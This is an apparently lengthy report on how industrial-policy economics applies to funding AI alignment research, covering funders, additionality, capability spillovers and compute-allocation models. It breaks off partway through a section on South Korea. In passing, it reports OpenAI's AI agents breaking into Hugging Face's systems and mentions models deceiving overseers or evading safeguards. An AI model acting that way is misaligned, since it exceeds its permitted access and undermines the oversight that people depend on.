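# Industrial policy lessons for public and philanthropic funding of AI alignment research

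## Alignment research, its funders, and the dispute over industrial policy

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human oversight. Governments, charitable foundations and frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) each fund some of it. Researchers disagree about which methods will still work on systems much more capable than today's, so funders have to decide without a settled view whether to back one method, spread the money over several, or pay for the computers and software that all of them use.

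Economists have argued for decades over a similar decision in industrial policy, which is government action meant to change which industries or technologies grow, beyond general support for business. Hardly any of that literature mentions alignment, but the comparison is still worth making. A government that subsidises a chip technology and a foundation that funds an alignment method both commit money before anyone can know the result, and both depend on applicants who want the money and know more than the funder does.

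### The main research directions

A research direction is a technical approach to alignment with its own methods and assumptions. Interpretability researchers study the internal computations of a trained model to work out what they represent, hoping to detect deception or an unwanted goal that the model's answers would not reveal. Researchers working on oversight, often called scalable oversight, study how people can supervise systems that outperform them. In one proposed method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on questions such as what it means for a system to have a goal and when training would produce the goal its designers wanted.

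In formal verification, which borrows from safety-critical software engineering, researchers write a precise specification of acceptable behaviour and prove mathematically that a system meets it. In evaluation, testers put a model through tasks and staged situations to measure what it can do and how it behaves, including when there are signs that nobody is watching. Robustness research aims at systems that keep behaving well in unfamiliar conditions or under deliberate attack, such as prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

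The directions overlap, and many researchers work in more than one, but they depend on different assumptions about the future. Interpretability is useful only if people can understand enough of a model's internals, and formal verification only if people can specify what "safe" means for a system that acts in the open world. Evaluations give usable results sooner, but a test that finds a dangerous behaviour does not remove it.

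Alignment research also affects people who did not pay for it, which economists call a spillover. For example, a published method for catching deceptive models can help labs and users that did not fund it. Alignment research can also make AI systems more powerful, which is called a capability spillover. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. Researchers developed it partly to convey human preferences to machines, and it then became one of the techniques that turned language models into commercial chatbots. Industrial policy funders usually welcome spillovers, but alignment funders have to distinguish those that make AI safer from those that make it more powerful.

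### Who pays, and how much

There is no reliable total for spending on alignment research, because almost every published figure covers something broader. "AI safety" usually includes people's misuse of AI as well as misbehaviour by the systems themselves, and "AI security" focuses more on cyberattacks and weapons.

In Britain, headline funding figures can be very different from the amount spent on alignment research. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies ways to reduce their risks, received £240m in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) received at least £1bn in the same review, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. ARIA funds high-risk research in many sciences, and built its Safeguarded AI programme around formal verification. For comparison, UKRI, the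 country's main public research funder, has committed £1.6bn over four years to all kinds of AI.

In October 2026 the government added a package of around £600m for AI security. Collins (2026), in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, listed the items:

| Item | Government money |
|---|---|
| New projects to improve cyber defences | £130m |
| AI Security Institute (extra funding) | £120m |
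| Laboratory using AI to detect biological threats | £100m |
| Countermeasures against pathogens | £65m |
| Fund investing in British robotics, autonomous systems and manufacturing companies | £60m |
| AI research and procurement contracts | £60m |
| Local AI work through regional mayors | £30m |
| Research on the economic impact of AI | £23m |
| Chip design academy | £18m |
| Prize for AI solutions to public policy problems | £15m |

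Most of this money is not for alignment research. The biosecurity and cyber items defend against harm that people might do with AI, and the £60m investment fund is ordinary industrial policy. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* quotes a statement in which the government justified the package by the need for resilience to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". The AI Security Institute's £120m is about a fifth of the money, and the institute will not spend all of it on alignment, since much of its work is testing models for dangerous abilities.

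Only a small part of the institute's budget has gone to outside researchers through open calls. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, totalled £5m, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The programme closest to alignment research itself is the Alignment Project. Its team has since left, and its second round has not appeared.

Less information is available on other governments. In China, the research organisation Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. However, EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) found no figures for targeted funding.

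Coefficient Giving has been the central foundation in funding alignment research. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set it up, and it was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It has directed more than $8bn since 2014, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), but that sum includes global health and animal welfare. Its $36m grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit, reported by Stan in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), gives a better sense of the scale of its alignment funding. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

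The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is far richer but has so far given away little. Its stake in the company was worth about $167bn at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41m in grants that year, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times on the foundation's tax filing. The grants equalled roughly 0.025% of the stake's value. Giving in 2025 is a poor guide to future grants, because the foundation began the year with $14m on hand and took its present form only in October.

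Giving has increased in 2026, but mostly for purposes other than alignment. The OpenAI Foundation lists three programmes: life sciences, "AI resilience", and civil society. Alignment would fall under AI resilience, but the foundation publishes no total for alignment spending. Under the other two programmes, it has announced more than $125m for health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50m for 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined its board in September, but it is unclear whether this will change how the foundation divides its funding.

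Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 has raised larger hopes. At the listing price, the company was worth $1.5 trillion, and the 80 per cent of their shares that its seven co-founders have promised to give away was worth $112bn, AsiaOne reported. Anthropic is also committing 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75bn at that price, to a new Public Benefit Fund. Counting these commitments and a scheme that matches employees' donations, the company estimates that roughly a fifth of its stock will go to public benefit, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

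We don't know how much of this will reach alignment research, but the fraction is likely to be small and delayed. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and possible recipients range from global health to animal welfare. The Public Benefit Fund is meant for other things. According to *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because that work has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. The only use for the fund that Anthropic describes at any length is helping workers displaced by AI.

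Forecasts of total giving from AI wealth should be discounted in the same way. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy, but Stan noted that this projection covers all causes and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI will go public.

Money from this source also rises and falls with the companies that alignment researchers study. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the frontier labs are to lose some 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years, and how much safety funding would be lost as a result. He suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, are heavily invested in AI. One person he consulted had got a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of such a fall from an AI model, but would have guessed higher. Another thought the lost funding might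 matter less than it seems, since a crash would probably slow AI progress and make the research less urgent, but that argument holds only if progress slows as much as funding does.

The largest gap in the funding data is the labs' own spending, since no frontier lab is known to publish a total for alignment. The companies' size gives some idea of the possible scale. Collins noted that Anthropic had more than $12bn in operating expenses last year, so the British institute's extra £120m, about $160m, equals little more than one per cent of one lab's annual costs. An outside funder cannot match the labs' spending, so it has to look for additionality, meaning research that would not have happened without its grant, and avoid crowding out, where its money replaces private spending on the same work.

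### The dispute over industrial policy

Sceptics of industrial policy start by distinguishing targeted from general support. Writing for the free-market Mercatus Center, Thierer and Haaland (2021) place policies on a spectrum between the two in *Does the United States Need a More Targeted Industrial Policy*. Targeted measures, such as nationalisation and special tax breaks, favour particular firms or sectors, while general measures, such as broad tax cuts and secure property rights, are open to everyone. They object to the targeted end, where governments pick winners by choosing in advance which firm, technology or research direction gets support.

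One of their two objections is that officials have no good way to tell whether a technology will succeed before it has proved itself, while in a market many firms try different things with their own money and drop what fails. Thierer and Haaland also cite the economist Don Lavoie, who mapped the views of American advocates of industrial policy in the 1980s. Some wanted to rescue old industries and others to build new ones, and some sided with labour and others with business. Lavoie took this spread as a sign that nobody had a clear view of where the money should go. A sceptic could point to similar disagreements among alignment researchers today.

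The other objection is that when officials can direct money to one firm, every firm has a reason to lobby for it. Over time this can lead to capture, in which a funder comes to serve the interests of those it funds or regulates. Foundations have no voters or campaign donors to please, but the objection also applies to them because they have grantees, former colleagues and founders with shares in AI companies.

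Sceptics usually accept that markets underinvest in research, but they doubt that a government agency would correct this better than competition would. Where the state must act, they prefer neutral support, which is open to any approach on the same terms, such as a research tax credit or an open call. Thierer and Haaland favour prizes and competitions in particular, because taxpayers risk less and entrants choose the method.

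The case against industrial policy is weaker for alignment research in one respect. If a government stays out of the chip industry, customers will still choose among chips. But few customers will pay for assurance that a future AI system would not deceive its overseers, so for much of alignment research there is no market to make the choices that officials make badly. The information problem remains, because the lack of a market does not help grant committees judge which research to fund.

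Ricardo Hausmann and Dani Rodrik, both of Harvard, argued in their 2006 paper *Doomed to Choose* that governments cannot be neutral between industries. Firms depend on inputs that only governments supply, such as roads, training, standards and rules, and most of these inputs help some industries more than others. A port, for example, helps exporters of heavy goods but does little for a call centre. No government can supply everything that every possible industry would need, so each budget favours some industries, whether or not anybody intended it. Hausmann and Rodrik thought that governments that did not choose deliberately would choose without noticing, and they wanted governments to learn openly from firms which inputs were missing.

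Their argument applies to research grants with little adjustment. The terms of the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund are not neutral, even though the institute's *Grants* page describes the fund as open to innovative topics beyond its own priorities. The fund limits awards to between £50,000 and £200,000, accepts only academic institutions and nonprofits, and normally pays monthly in arrears. Those terms suit a university group with a finance office and a modest project, but not a new organisation without reserves or a team that needs to train large models.

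Gordon, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues in *The Dilemma of Picking Winners* that governments end up backing single firms more because only one or two can do the job than because of cronyism. Intel, for instance, is the only American company that manufactures leading-edge logic chips at home. If many firms could already do the work, there would be little reason to subsidise it. Gordon still considers the practice risky, because a government that has sunk money into one supplier finds it hard to withdraw, and the supplier can become too important to fail, as Lockheed did in 1971. He recommends offers open to any firm that reaches a stated goal, projects built in parts so that another firm can take over, and terms that prepare both sides for the end of support. Several alignment directions also have only a handful of capable organisations, so his warning about dependence probably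 matters more to their funders than the textbook picture of officials choosing among many candidates.

The economist Mariana Mazzucato goes further and regards public direction of technology as something to be proud of. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argued that American public agencies had paid for the early, risky stages of the technologies behind the iPhone, including the internet and satellite positioning. *Mission Economy* (2021) took the Apollo programme as its model. In mission-oriented funding, a government sets a goal with a deadline but leaves the means partly open, so that many organisations compete to reach it. Thierer and Haaland reject Mazzucato's history in a chapter titled "Industrial Policy Did Not Give Us the Internet and the iPhone".

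The camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Mazzucato's missions, the sceptics' prizes and Gordon's open offers all set a goal and leave some freedom in how to reach it. The camps still disagree about how specific the goal should be, how much money to commit to it, and whether officials can be trusted to stop funding. Economists have tested some of these questions on actual industrial policies, and the results don't fully support either side.

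### Three ways to spend the money

For an alignment funder, the dispute is about which of three options to choose. The first is a large bet, meaning a grant big enough to build an organisation or programme around one research direction. Coefficient Giving's $36m for Redwood Research is on that scale. Such a grant pays for staff and continuity and allows more ambitious work, but all the sceptics' objections about information apply to it.

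A portfolio is a set of grants chosen so that they do not all fail for the same reason. The Challenge Fund's £5m could pay for 25 projects at the maximum award, but 25 interpretability projects would all fail if models turned out to be impossible to interpret.

Enabling infrastructure consists of the compute, model access, software, data and standards that many research directions use. Mahajan and Trefethen made the usual case for it in health research: some datasets are never created because "no individual institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them". Of the three options, it comes nearest to neutral support, though Hausmann and Rodrik's point applies here too. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its Tinker service to study models whose weights are public. These credits are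 valuable to researchers who run experiments on such models but of little use to theorists.

Most funders combine these. The AI Security Institute adds compute to some of its grants, and Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lets applicants request any combination of money, office space and compute. Funders therefore have to decide how much of each kind of support to provide, and in what order. A funder that begins with small grants and shared tools can learn something about the research directions before it commits to one, but AI systems keep improving in the meantime. Beginning with the large bet produces a working organisation sooner, but the funder may find out that it chose the wrong direction only after several years, with most of the budget spent.

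## Working out what public money would add

A public grant for alignment research is worth making only if it leads to research that would not have happened otherwise, or would have happened too late. That depends on what the frontier labs and other funders would do without the grant. Economists have a long-standing argument for why companies spend too little on research, and fairly good evidence on how companies react when governments pay for some of it. Nearly all of that evidence comes from other fields, mainly medicine and defence.

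### Why companies spend too little on research

The economist Richard Nelson set out the basic argument in 1959, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. A company decides how much research to do by comparing the cost with the profit it expects. But the results often help other companies too, including competitors, and the company cannot charge them for all of that benefit. Suppose a project costs £10m, would earn the company £6m and would be worth another £20m to everyone else. The company will turn the project down, even though society would gain from it.

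Nelson expected the problem to be worst in basic research, where nobody can predict which products the results will improve. He made a partial exception for large companies with many product lines, because an unexpected result is more likely to be useful somewhere in the business. Frontier labs may fit this exception better than most companies. They sell general-purpose models, so they can use a wide range of findings about how models work.

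In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow added that information is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what a result is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Research is also risky, and companies can't fully insure against failure, since a researcher who gets paid either way has less reason to succeed. Patents help the inventor earn a return, but they also restrict the use of knowledge that would cost almost nothing to share. Even with a patent, competitors can imitate the invention or wait for the patent to run out, as Nicholas Bloom explains in Stanford GSB's *The Five Best Policies to Promote Innovation*.

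This argument is about the total amount of research. It gives a government a reason to spend money but doesn't show that any particular grant will increase the total.

### Additionality

Additionality is the outcome with the grant minus the outcome without it. Suppose a government gives a university £10m for research on detecting deception in AI models. The amount of new research depends on what the labs had planned:

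| What labs would have spent on the same work | What they do after the grant | Total with the grant | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | £10m | £10m |
| £6m | Cancel their project | £10m | £4m |
| £10m | Cancel their project | £10m | Nothing |

In every case, the government would see that it paid £10m and that the university did the research and published papers. It therefore couldn't learn much about additionality by counting papers. A funder has to estimate what the labs would have done without its money, and the labs don't have to reveal their plans.

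The effect of public money also depends on how labs spend what they save. If they cancel a £6m project and spend the £6m on other alignment research, the field still gains £10m. If they spend it on training a larger model, the government has in effect paid for capability research.

A grant can also add more alignment research than it pays for, an effect economists call crowding in. The funded research might produce a dataset or method that makes the labs' own alignment work more productive, so that they decide to do more of it.

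The value of a grant also depends on timing. If a lab would have done the same £10m of research two years later, the grant adds nothing to the eventual total but makes the results available sooner. That would matter little in many fields, but it could matter a great deal in alignment if dangerous systems arrive within those two years. A project that nobody else would have funded at the start can also lose its additionality while it is running, as part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme did.

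### Evidence from medicine and defence

It is hard to measure how much research public money adds because governments tend to fund promising areas, which also attract companies. If public and private research rise together, the public money may not have caused any of the private increase.

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues avoided this problem by using a funding rule at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of medical research. Committees score the applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are of very similar quality, so which of them get funded is close to chance. Among the 25 applications on either side of the cut-off, the economists expected about half of those in each research area to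 be funded. Some areas did better than that by luck, and they treated the extra money as a windfall.

They then counted patents by private companies in more than 14,000 combinations of disease, scientific field and year. An extra $10m for a research area led to about 2.7 more private patents in that area. To test for crowding out, they included patents on related topics even if these did not cite NIH-funded work. The total would not have risen if public research had simply replaced private research. The effect on patents that directly cited NIH-funded work was slightly smaller, at 2.3.

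The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and its margin of error runs from about zero to more than five patents. A simpler comparison, without the windfalls, gave 3.6 patents with much less uncertainty, but it is more open to the objection that the NIH funds promising areas. Patents are also an incomplete measure of crowding out. As Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge, private patenting could rise even if companies spent less on research, because public research can make private spending more productive.

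More than half of the additional patents were mainly for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. The benefits were also slow to reach patients, with fewer than 5 per cent of grants producing research cited in a patent for an approved drug within twenty years of the award. This evidence gives little support to alignment funders who expect useful results within a few years.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) looked directly at private research spending, using data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms. A growing industry can attract both public and private money, so they isolated the effect of public funding by using defence research, since military budgets change largely for political reasons. They predicted each industry's defence research funding from changes in the national defence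 research budget, then checked whether private research spending followed.

Moretti and his co-authors found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, private research spending there rose by roughly 5 per cent. The two percentages apply to different totals, so this does not mean 50p of private money for every public pound. Research employment rose as well, which suggests that the extra money did not only raise researchers' pay. Austan Goolsbee had argued in 1998 that much of America's federal research spending had only that effect.

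Neither result transfers easily to alignment, because in both cases the company has a potential buyer. A drug company that builds on NIH research can sell the drug, and a defence contractor that invests alongside the government can hope for a contract. Public money could plausibly crowd in private spending on alignment research that makes a model more useful to customers, but there is much less reason to expect this for research on dangers that customers do not notice. Experienced alignment researchers are also scarce, so a large grant could just move them from one alignment team to another.

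Governments can support research in other ways than by grants. Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, compared the main policies and concluded that tax credits and direct public funding work best in the short run, while increasing the supply of skilled people probably does more in the longer run. They also rated the evidence behind each policy. These are some of the ratings, from a version that Van Reenen (2022) presented:

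| Policy | Quality of evidence | How conclusive it is | When effects appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tax credits | High | High | Short run |
| Skilled immigration | High | High | Short to medium run |
| Direct research grants | Medium | Medium | Medium run |
| More science and engineering students | Medium | Medium | Long run |
| Grand innovation challenges | Low | Low | Medium run |

The ratings describe how much economists know about each policy, so a low rating does not mean the policy fails. Tax credits are easier to study because many similar firms receive them on known terms, whereas each grand challenge is different. The high rating for skilled immigration matters for alignment because admitting more researchers eases a shortage that could otherwise limit how much research a new grant adds.

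### What the labs would pay for themselves

Frontier labs have strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of models that present invented claims as fact. These errors deter banks and other cautious customers, so a lab that fixed them would gain a large advantage over its competitors. Trout expects competition to produce plenty of safety research on failures that are frequent and hurt customers.

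A lab that reduces the chance of a rare catastrophe gains little from customers, who can't observe the improvement, and may fall behind a competitor in the meantime. The labs also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the whole American nuclear industry lost public support, including operators that had been careful. A serious AI accident could do the same to every lab, so each one gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. Exploratory research also has high upfront costs and results that others can copy, as in Nelson's argument.

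Trout's evidence that labs actually neglect catastrophic risks is weaker than the theory. He cites news reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted more priority for safety research, but such a survey cannot show how much a lab would fund. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and he recommends compulsory insurance. Under his proposal, the labs might jointly own an insurer that paid for safety research, much as nuclear operators created their own insurer and safety institute. If they did, some public grants would duplicate work the industry was already funding.

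*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research compute during one week of 2026. The company spent $5.56bn on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter. If research accounted for between half and three quarters of that, safety compute cost very roughly $170m to $250m for the quarter. The week may not have been typical, and "safety" covers more than alignment.

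Even so, the figure makes older estimates of the field look out of date. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, estimated global spending on alignment, including by the labs, at less than $400m a year. He proposed a Global Alignment Fund and calculated that 11 governments could increase the total almost tenfold by contributing 1 per cent of their research budgets. His calculation assumes that existing funders would not cut back in response. The bigger the labs' own programmes are, the less safe that assumption is, and the more important it is for public money to fund work the labs would not do.

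The same accounts also weaken the case for a tax credit, which Bloom and colleagues rate highly. A credit would reward whatever the labs chose to label as alignment research. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool, and its 6 per cent figure relies on staff labelling their work as best they could, so a tax authority would struggle to tell new research from relabelled existing work. An ordinary credit would also do nothing for the labs that make losses, or for nonprofits, which pay no tax.

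In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI described which research it thinks outsiders should do and announced $7.5m (about £5.6m) for the Alignment Project, the British-led fund for independent research. This brought the fund's total to more than £27m. OpenAI argued that frontier labs are best placed for work that needs advanced models and a lot of compute, but that "labs do not retain a comparative advantage" in many other kinds of research, such as conceptual and theoretical work that may not fit any company's plans. It also wanted research that would still be useful if today's main methods stop working on more capable systems.

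This account suits OpenAI in several ways. The grant is cheap, at about 0.15 per cent of the $5bn or more that the company reportedly spent on research and development in 2024, and it earns some goodwill. The proposed division of labour also keeps experiments on the most advanced models inside the labs. Outsiders find those experiments difficult largely because the labs control access. Public compute would solve only part of that problem, because it wouldn't give researchers the labs' models. OpenAI also doesn't mention checking whether a lab's claims about its own safety are true, a job for which outsiders have an obvious advantage.

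What OpenAI says about theory is more believable, because it also follows from the labs' incentives. A mathematical result about when training produces the intended goal would help every lab without giving any of them a lead. OpenAI also accepted the Alignment Project's existing selection process, and its money went to proposals that experts had already reviewed but the fund could not otherwise afford. That is good evidence of additionality, provided the British government did not reduce its own contribution in response to OpenAI's.

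A funder with more good applications than money could go further and copy the NIH study by following applicants just below its cut-off as well as those just above, to see how many rejected projects went ahead anyway. Alignment programmes are too small for precise estimates, but following even 20 or 30 rejected projects would give a funder a better idea of additionality than it has now.

### When spillovers do harm

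The standard argument for subsidies is that the more a project benefits people who did not pay for it, the more the government should be willing to contribute. This does not hold for alignment research that also makes AI systems more powerful. If more powerful systems are dangerous, this capability spillover harms the public, and a funder has to subtract that harm from the safety benefit. A project that advances capabilities enough could do more harm than good, even if it fully succeeds as alignment research.

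Additionality applies to harms as well as benefits, which makes it harder to work out what funding adds. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, helped with safety but also drew more money into building powerful models, and people still disagree about the net effect. Someone who thinks labs would have found another way to make chatbots useful within a year will count only a small harm, because the research brought the change forward a little.

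Labs already have a reason to pay for alignment research that has large commercial benefits. Public money spent on it is likely to add little, and the research is more likely than other alignment work to speed up capabilities. As a rule of thumb, public money is better spent on research that helps people detect a model's deception without making the model better at anything a customer wants.

The rule has exceptions. A lab might keep commercially useful safety research secret, and a public version could then help other labs become safer while also helping them catch up. A safety method with no commercial benefit may also go unused. Labs adopted human feedback quickly because it improved their products, but they won't use a method that makes a model slower or less capable without regulation or pressure from customers. A funder that avoids capability spillovers altogether may end up paying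 for methods that labs never use.

### Whether a temporary subsidy could be enough

Some subsidies can end because they change what companies want to do. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hemous, 2012) uses a model of clean and dirty energy to set out the conditions under which this happens.

In their model, researchers choose whether to improve the clean technology or the dirty one. The profit from each depends on the price of what the technology produces, the size of its market, and how advanced it already is. Being behind can attract research to a technology, because its product is scarcer and fetches a higher price. But if the two technologies can easily replace each other, buyers use the better one, and market size and existing progress outweigh the price effect. Researchers then work on the dirty technology because it is ahead, and that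 puts it further ahead.

A government can break this cycle by paying researchers to work on the clean technology. Each improvement makes the next one more profitable, so once the clean technology is far enough ahead, companies keep improving it with their own money and the subsidy can stop. Delay makes this more expensive, because the dirty technology keeps improving and the gap to close gets wider.

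Whether this works depends on how easily one technology can replace the other. Economists measure that ease by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of clean to dirty energy used when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. In the model, a temporary subsidy can prevent environmental disaster only if this elasticity is at least 1/(1 − α), where α measures the importance of machines in production. With α at one third, the value the economists used, the threshold is 1.5. If the elasticity is between 1 and 1.5, a subsidy can still redirect research, but economic growth keeps raising the use of dirty energy, so the government has to keep intervening.

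Most alignment research does not compete with capability research in this way. People use interpretability tools on powerful models rather than in place of them, so the tools and the models are complements. In the economic model, research on complements tends to go to whichever is holding the other back. Labs' efforts to reduce invented claims fit this pattern, since those errors limit sales. A hidden risk of catastrophe does not limit sales until it is too late, so the market gives labs no such incentive to reduce it. A funder should expect to keep paying for tools that address such risks, unless regulators or insurers create lasting demand.

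The argument for a temporary subsidy is stronger for attempts to build a different kind of AI, with safety guarantees designed in from the start. Such a system could replace today's models if it worked about as well. For a temporary subsidy to work, progress would also have to build on itself within the new approach, the subsidy would have to be large enough to close the gap while ordinary models keep improving, and customers would have to choose the safer system once it was nearly as good. Closing the gap looks very demanding, given how much the labs spend on ordinary models. Acemoglu and his co-authors also recommended a carbon tax alongside the research subsidy, to discourage use of the dirty technology in the meantime. The equivalent for AI would be liability or safety rules, which a research funder cannot impose.

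### Moving compute from other uses into safety

A government could also require a lab to do more safety research itself. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this in a paper dated November 2026. He asked whether the compute should come from the share that serves customers or the share that makes models more capable.

The model covers a single lab during an 18-month "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. The lab initially devotes 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance that, without intervention, people permanently lose control of AI. That figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan repeated the analysis with 25 per cent.

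Half of the danger depends on how long the lab spends at each level of capability, and half on how far capability advances. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of this learning happens without dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns to compute, so doubling safety compute from 5 to 10 per cent of the total speeds up learning by only about a fifth. A regulator tries to minimise danger, subject to a limit on how much service customers lose and a maximum delay of 12 months.

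Taking compute from customers leaves the pace of AI progress unchanged. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but also delays the better service customers would get from the finished system. The better source depends on what share of compute customers could use once the takeoff is over. If they could use more than 63.5 per cent, the extra safety compute should come from customers at first; if less, some should come from capability research.

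The table gives the chance of catastrophe under the best policies Gan found, starting from 75 per cent. The limit in the left-hand column is the share of the period's customer services that the regulator is willing to give up.

| Limit on lost services | Compute taken only from customers | Also from research, if customers can later use all the freed compute | Also from research, if they can use none of it |
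|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

With a small limit, the source hardly matters, and timing matters more. If the lab spends a constant share of just under 15 per cent of its compute on safety, the risk falls to 57.7 per cent. If it starts with more than a third and reduces the share over time, the risk falls to 51 per cent at the same cost to customers, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later. If the risk starts at 25 per cent, the same approach reduces it to about 14 per cent.

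Gan also tested a case where the regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. Uncertainty about capability spillovers mattered much more than uncertainty about how productive the research is, which made little difference. In one of the main cases, not knowing whether safety work also advanced capability could leave the risk 5.9 percentage points higher than it needed to be, and learning the answer removed that excess entirely. This is a good reason for funders to pay for measuring capability spillovers, which hardly anyone has tried to do.

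The percentages deserve little weight. Gan set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, a guess taken from the same scenario. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as that, taking compute from capability research would reduce the danger by less than taking it from customers. The answer on who should give up compute also switches to capability research if that research starts with more than 64 per cent of the total. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and internal use.

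The model also leaves out competing labs that react, using a deadline in place of a rival, and it assumes the lab obeys the regulator perfectly. The total supply of compute doesn't respond to the policy, customers' losses aren't measured in money, and Gan searched only some of the possible policies. Safety knowledge depends only on time and compute, so the model can't be used to estimate the effect of grants that pay for researchers.

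A grant could buy little compute relative to what a large AI lab uses. One percentage point of Anthropic's compute bill in the second quarter of 2026 was about $56m, more than the Alignment Project's entire fund. Raising safety's share of that bill from 5 to 15 per cent would have cost about $560m for one lab over three months. Only the labs, or a government with the power to compel them, could make a change of that size.

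## What happened when governments picked industries and technologies

The results of government efforts to pick industries and technologies are harder to interpret than supporters or opponents of industrial policy tend to admit. Supporters cite South Korean steel, while opponents cite Solyndra, an American solar company that went bankrupt owing more than half a billion dollars in government-backed loans. Neither example shows what would have happened without the policy.

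### Why success stories prove little

Governments tend to subsidise promising industries and research, so a subsidised industry might have grown anyway. To measure a subsidy's effect, economists need to compare the industries, firms or places that received it with similar ones that did not.

Disappointing results can mislead in the same way. Early studies found that heavily subsidised or protected industries tended to perform worse than others, and many economists took this as evidence against industrial policy. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, a review of the evidence, used a simple model to show why that conclusion doesn't follow. An industry's growth, g, is

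g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

Here A is how fast the industry would grow if markets worked perfectly, θ is the severity of the market failure holding it back (from 0 to 1), and s is the subsidy (also from 0 to 1). The last term, φα(s), is the cost of running the subsidy, which rises more steeply as the subsidy gets larger. A government that cares only about growth will give more to industries with worse market failures, but it won't correct those failures completely because the last part of the correction costs too much.

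The table works this out for two imaginary industries, with A set at 10 and the cost at 5s².

| Market failure (θ) | Best subsidy (s) | Growth without subsidy | Growth with subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

The industry with the larger subsidy still grows more slowly, even though the subsidy helped it a lot. A researcher who saw only the subsidies and the growth rates would conclude that subsidies do harm. A corrupt government that gave money to its friends in weak industries would produce the same pattern, so the researcher couldn't use it to judge whether a government had chosen well.

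Economists now look for cases where something outside the industry decided who got support. Even these studies do not settle the argument, as Juhász and colleagues acknowledge, because the support they examine was close to random. If it worked well, a sceptic can reply that officials choosing for themselves would have given it to whoever lobbied hardest, and if it worked badly, a supporter can reply that nobody proposed handing out subsidies at random.

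### South Korea's heavy industry drive

In 1973, South Korea's military ruler, Park Chung-hee, began pushing the country into six industries: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. His reasons were mainly military. The United States had signalled that it might withdraw its troops, North Korea was arming, and the South had almost no arms industry. Foreign lenders had doubted earlier versions of the plan. The World Bank had helped to block a steel mill in 1969 on the grounds that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel", meaning that other countries were relatively better at making it.

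The government's main tool was cheap credit. Subsidised "policy loans" made up half of all domestic lending and carried interest rates about 5 percentage points below normal. The government also gave the chosen industries tax breaks and let them import materials with little or no duty. After Park's assassination in 1979, his successors dismantled most of this support.

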